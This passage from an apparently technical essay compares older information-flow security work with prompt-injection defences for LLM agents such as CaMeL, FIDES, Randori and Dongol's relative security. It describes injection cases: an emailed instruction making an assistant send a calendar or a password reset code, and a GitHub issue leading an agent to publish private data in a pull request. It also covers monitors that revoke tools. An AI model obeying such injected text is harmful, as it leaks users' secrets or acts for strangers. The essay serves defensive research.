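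The claim that exceptions grow with use has less support. KSOS ended with almost all its high-integrity programs exempt from the integrity rules, and false alarms in Java programs encouraged programmers to approve flows that released nothing. No comparable study has followed an agent's policies over several years, but there are signs of similar pressure. Microsoft's policies for its coding assistant are looser than those in the FIDES paper, and nothing in Randori discourages its planner from making unnecessary endorsements.

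There is better evidence that the exceptions are hard to audit. A policy that admits every untrusted Boolean doesn't record why a particular one should be safe. An audit also has to cover the labels, the planner's questions and anything that happens outside the tracked part of the program. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls secure authorization of exceptions a longstanding challenge and notes that administrators can write overly permissive policies and developers can build faulty checks.

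### The case that it does not

Many agent exceptions are much narrower than a trusted subject's privileges. For as long as it ran, a trusted subject could downgrade any secret it had read. Typed answers, by contrast, carry a known number of bits. Randori's planner chooses which values to endorse before the agent reads real data, and endorsement in Randori's language provably can't leak secrets. The KSOS developers had no comparable guarantee for their trusted processes.

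Newer theory also supports auditing the exceptions instead of the whole program. Kanniwadi and Myers compare a realistic attacker with an imaginary, weaker one who can affect a program only through its downgrading statements. Their theorem covers programs that pass their type checker. For such a program p and every real attack A, some weaker attack B satisfies

⟦p | A⟧ ≈ ⟦p | B⟧,

where ≈ means that the program gives the same outputs and the attacker learns the same things. The stronger attacker gains nothing from its additional power, so a reviewer can concentrate on the downgrading statements. They verified the result in the Rocq proof checker.

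The theorem depends on the type checker catching every other flow. CaMeL doesn't meet that condition, since its retry loop and string handling let influence through without a downgrading statement. Garby and colleagues' language comes closer because its interpreter tracks labels throughout the agent, but its integrity guarantee still ends where a plan endorses something.

These advantages are also hard to combine. For example, a payment based on a file can use an endorsement fixed in advance, but neither the limit on bits nor the proof about secrets protects it. The closest precedents for the better agent designs are Jif's declassify expressions and HiStar's small wrapper, which already made exceptions narrower and easier to find than in KSOS.

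### A reader that text can persuade

Earlier downgraders also handled hostile data. HiStar's virus scanner read files that might have been written to attack it, and Clark and Wilson's transformation procedures took whatever someone typed as input. But conventional code follows fixed rules, so an attacker needs a flaw in those rules, and a programmer can correct the flaw once someone finds it.

A quarantined LLM can give a false answer without any programming fault, because the text it reads can manipulate its output. The nearest precedent is the human reviewer in a guard, whom a well-written message could also deceive. Clark and Wilson asked for certification that a procedure handles every possible input properly, which nobody can currently provide for a language model. The agent designs therefore leave the judgment to the model and use ordinary software to limit the consequences of its answer.

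Agents also need new exceptions for each task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts agents with Android apps. An app's developer knows its purpose, chooses its permissions from a fixed set and presents them to the user at installation. An agent receives a new task in ordinary language, and the task may change as the agent works. If a model writes the policy, the trusted part of the system becomes probabilistic.

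To judge such a policy, a reviewer would need to know whether it permits the same actions as the user's instructions in every state the system can reach. The paper treats checking this as an open problem, because ordinary language is ambiguous and any automated comparison would be probabilistic. For example, "Don't share sensitive data" has no exact meaning until someone specifies which data is sensitive.

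A reviewer can audit a declassify expression in a Jif program once and rely on the conclusion until the code changes. Randori's planner instead writes new endorsements for every request, and usually nobody reads them before they run. Fixed policies on tools still help, since a careful reviewer can audit them once, but they have less control over which flows are allowed when the planner can endorse more on its own authority.

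### Relative security as a replacement

Dongol tries to avoid writing a release policy for each task. In relative security, the criterion used to judge the tagged agents, the policy is the behavior of a reference agent that never obeys injected instructions.

Let P be the set of pairs of secrets that an attacker can tell apart by sending some input to the deployed agent, and let R be the corresponding set for the reference agent. Leaving aside details about starting states and timing, relative security requires

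P ⊆ R.

In other words, an injection may not let the attacker distinguish secrets that the task would never have let them distinguish.

The assistant may send the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. Suppose an attacker instead emails it an instruction to send the calendar, and it obeys. Relative security accepts this, because a meeting request would have revealed the same calendar. If the assistant also holds a password reset code and an injection makes it send the code too, relative security rejects the agent, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

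The calendar assistant violates robust declassification even when it behaves as intended, because the sender's email determines whether the calendar goes out. A designer could fix that by endorsing the test for meeting requests. Relative security doesn't require this endorsement, so it suits tasks that disclose data on request better.

Dongol also proves that an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if a monitor responds to the agent's first read of untrusted text by permanently revoking every tool an injection could call. The proof assumes that each injection makes a single call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. It covers an attacker who sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.

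This protection can block legitimate actions. In one reported attack that Dongol models, an issue on a public GitHub repository made an agent publish private data in a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Revoking the tool for creating pull requests stops the attack, but it would also stop a pull request that the user wanted. The criterion doesn't measure this loss because the reference agent runs under the same monitor, so even a monitor that refuses every call would satisfy it.

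Relative security can also accept a much larger leak than the task permits. Suppose the reference agent lets an attacker guess a six-digit code and answers whether the guess is right, but an injection makes the deployed agent send the whole code. The attacker could have told any two codes apart by guessing one of them, so every pair in P is also in R. But a wrong guess rules out only one of a million codes, while the injection reveals the right one immediately.

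Dongol's stricter version, uniform relative security, requires a fixed rule that matches each attacker input with an input to the reference agent and does not use the secrets. The agent that sends the code does not meet this requirement. Kanniwadi and Myers's comparison has a similar safeguard, because the same weaker attack has to work for every value of the secret.

Under both versions, a designer has to check an agent's tools together. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent is secure with either an inbox tool or a web-page fetching tool alone, but leaks information when it has both. Removing a tool can also make an accepted agent fail the check, if the reference agent needed that tool to reveal the same information legitimately.

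The criterion leaves out multi-agent systems, side channels, limits on the probability of a leak, and planner mistakes. It also requires a plan fixed before the agent reads untrusted text, so it applies more directly to CaMeL than to FIDES, whose planner chooses each step as results arrive. It also doesn't cover hijacking that leaks nothing, which is the most important omission for the relaxations in the table. An agent that pays a forged bill or deletes a calendar event at a stranger's request can be relatively secure if the action reveals none of the user's secrets.
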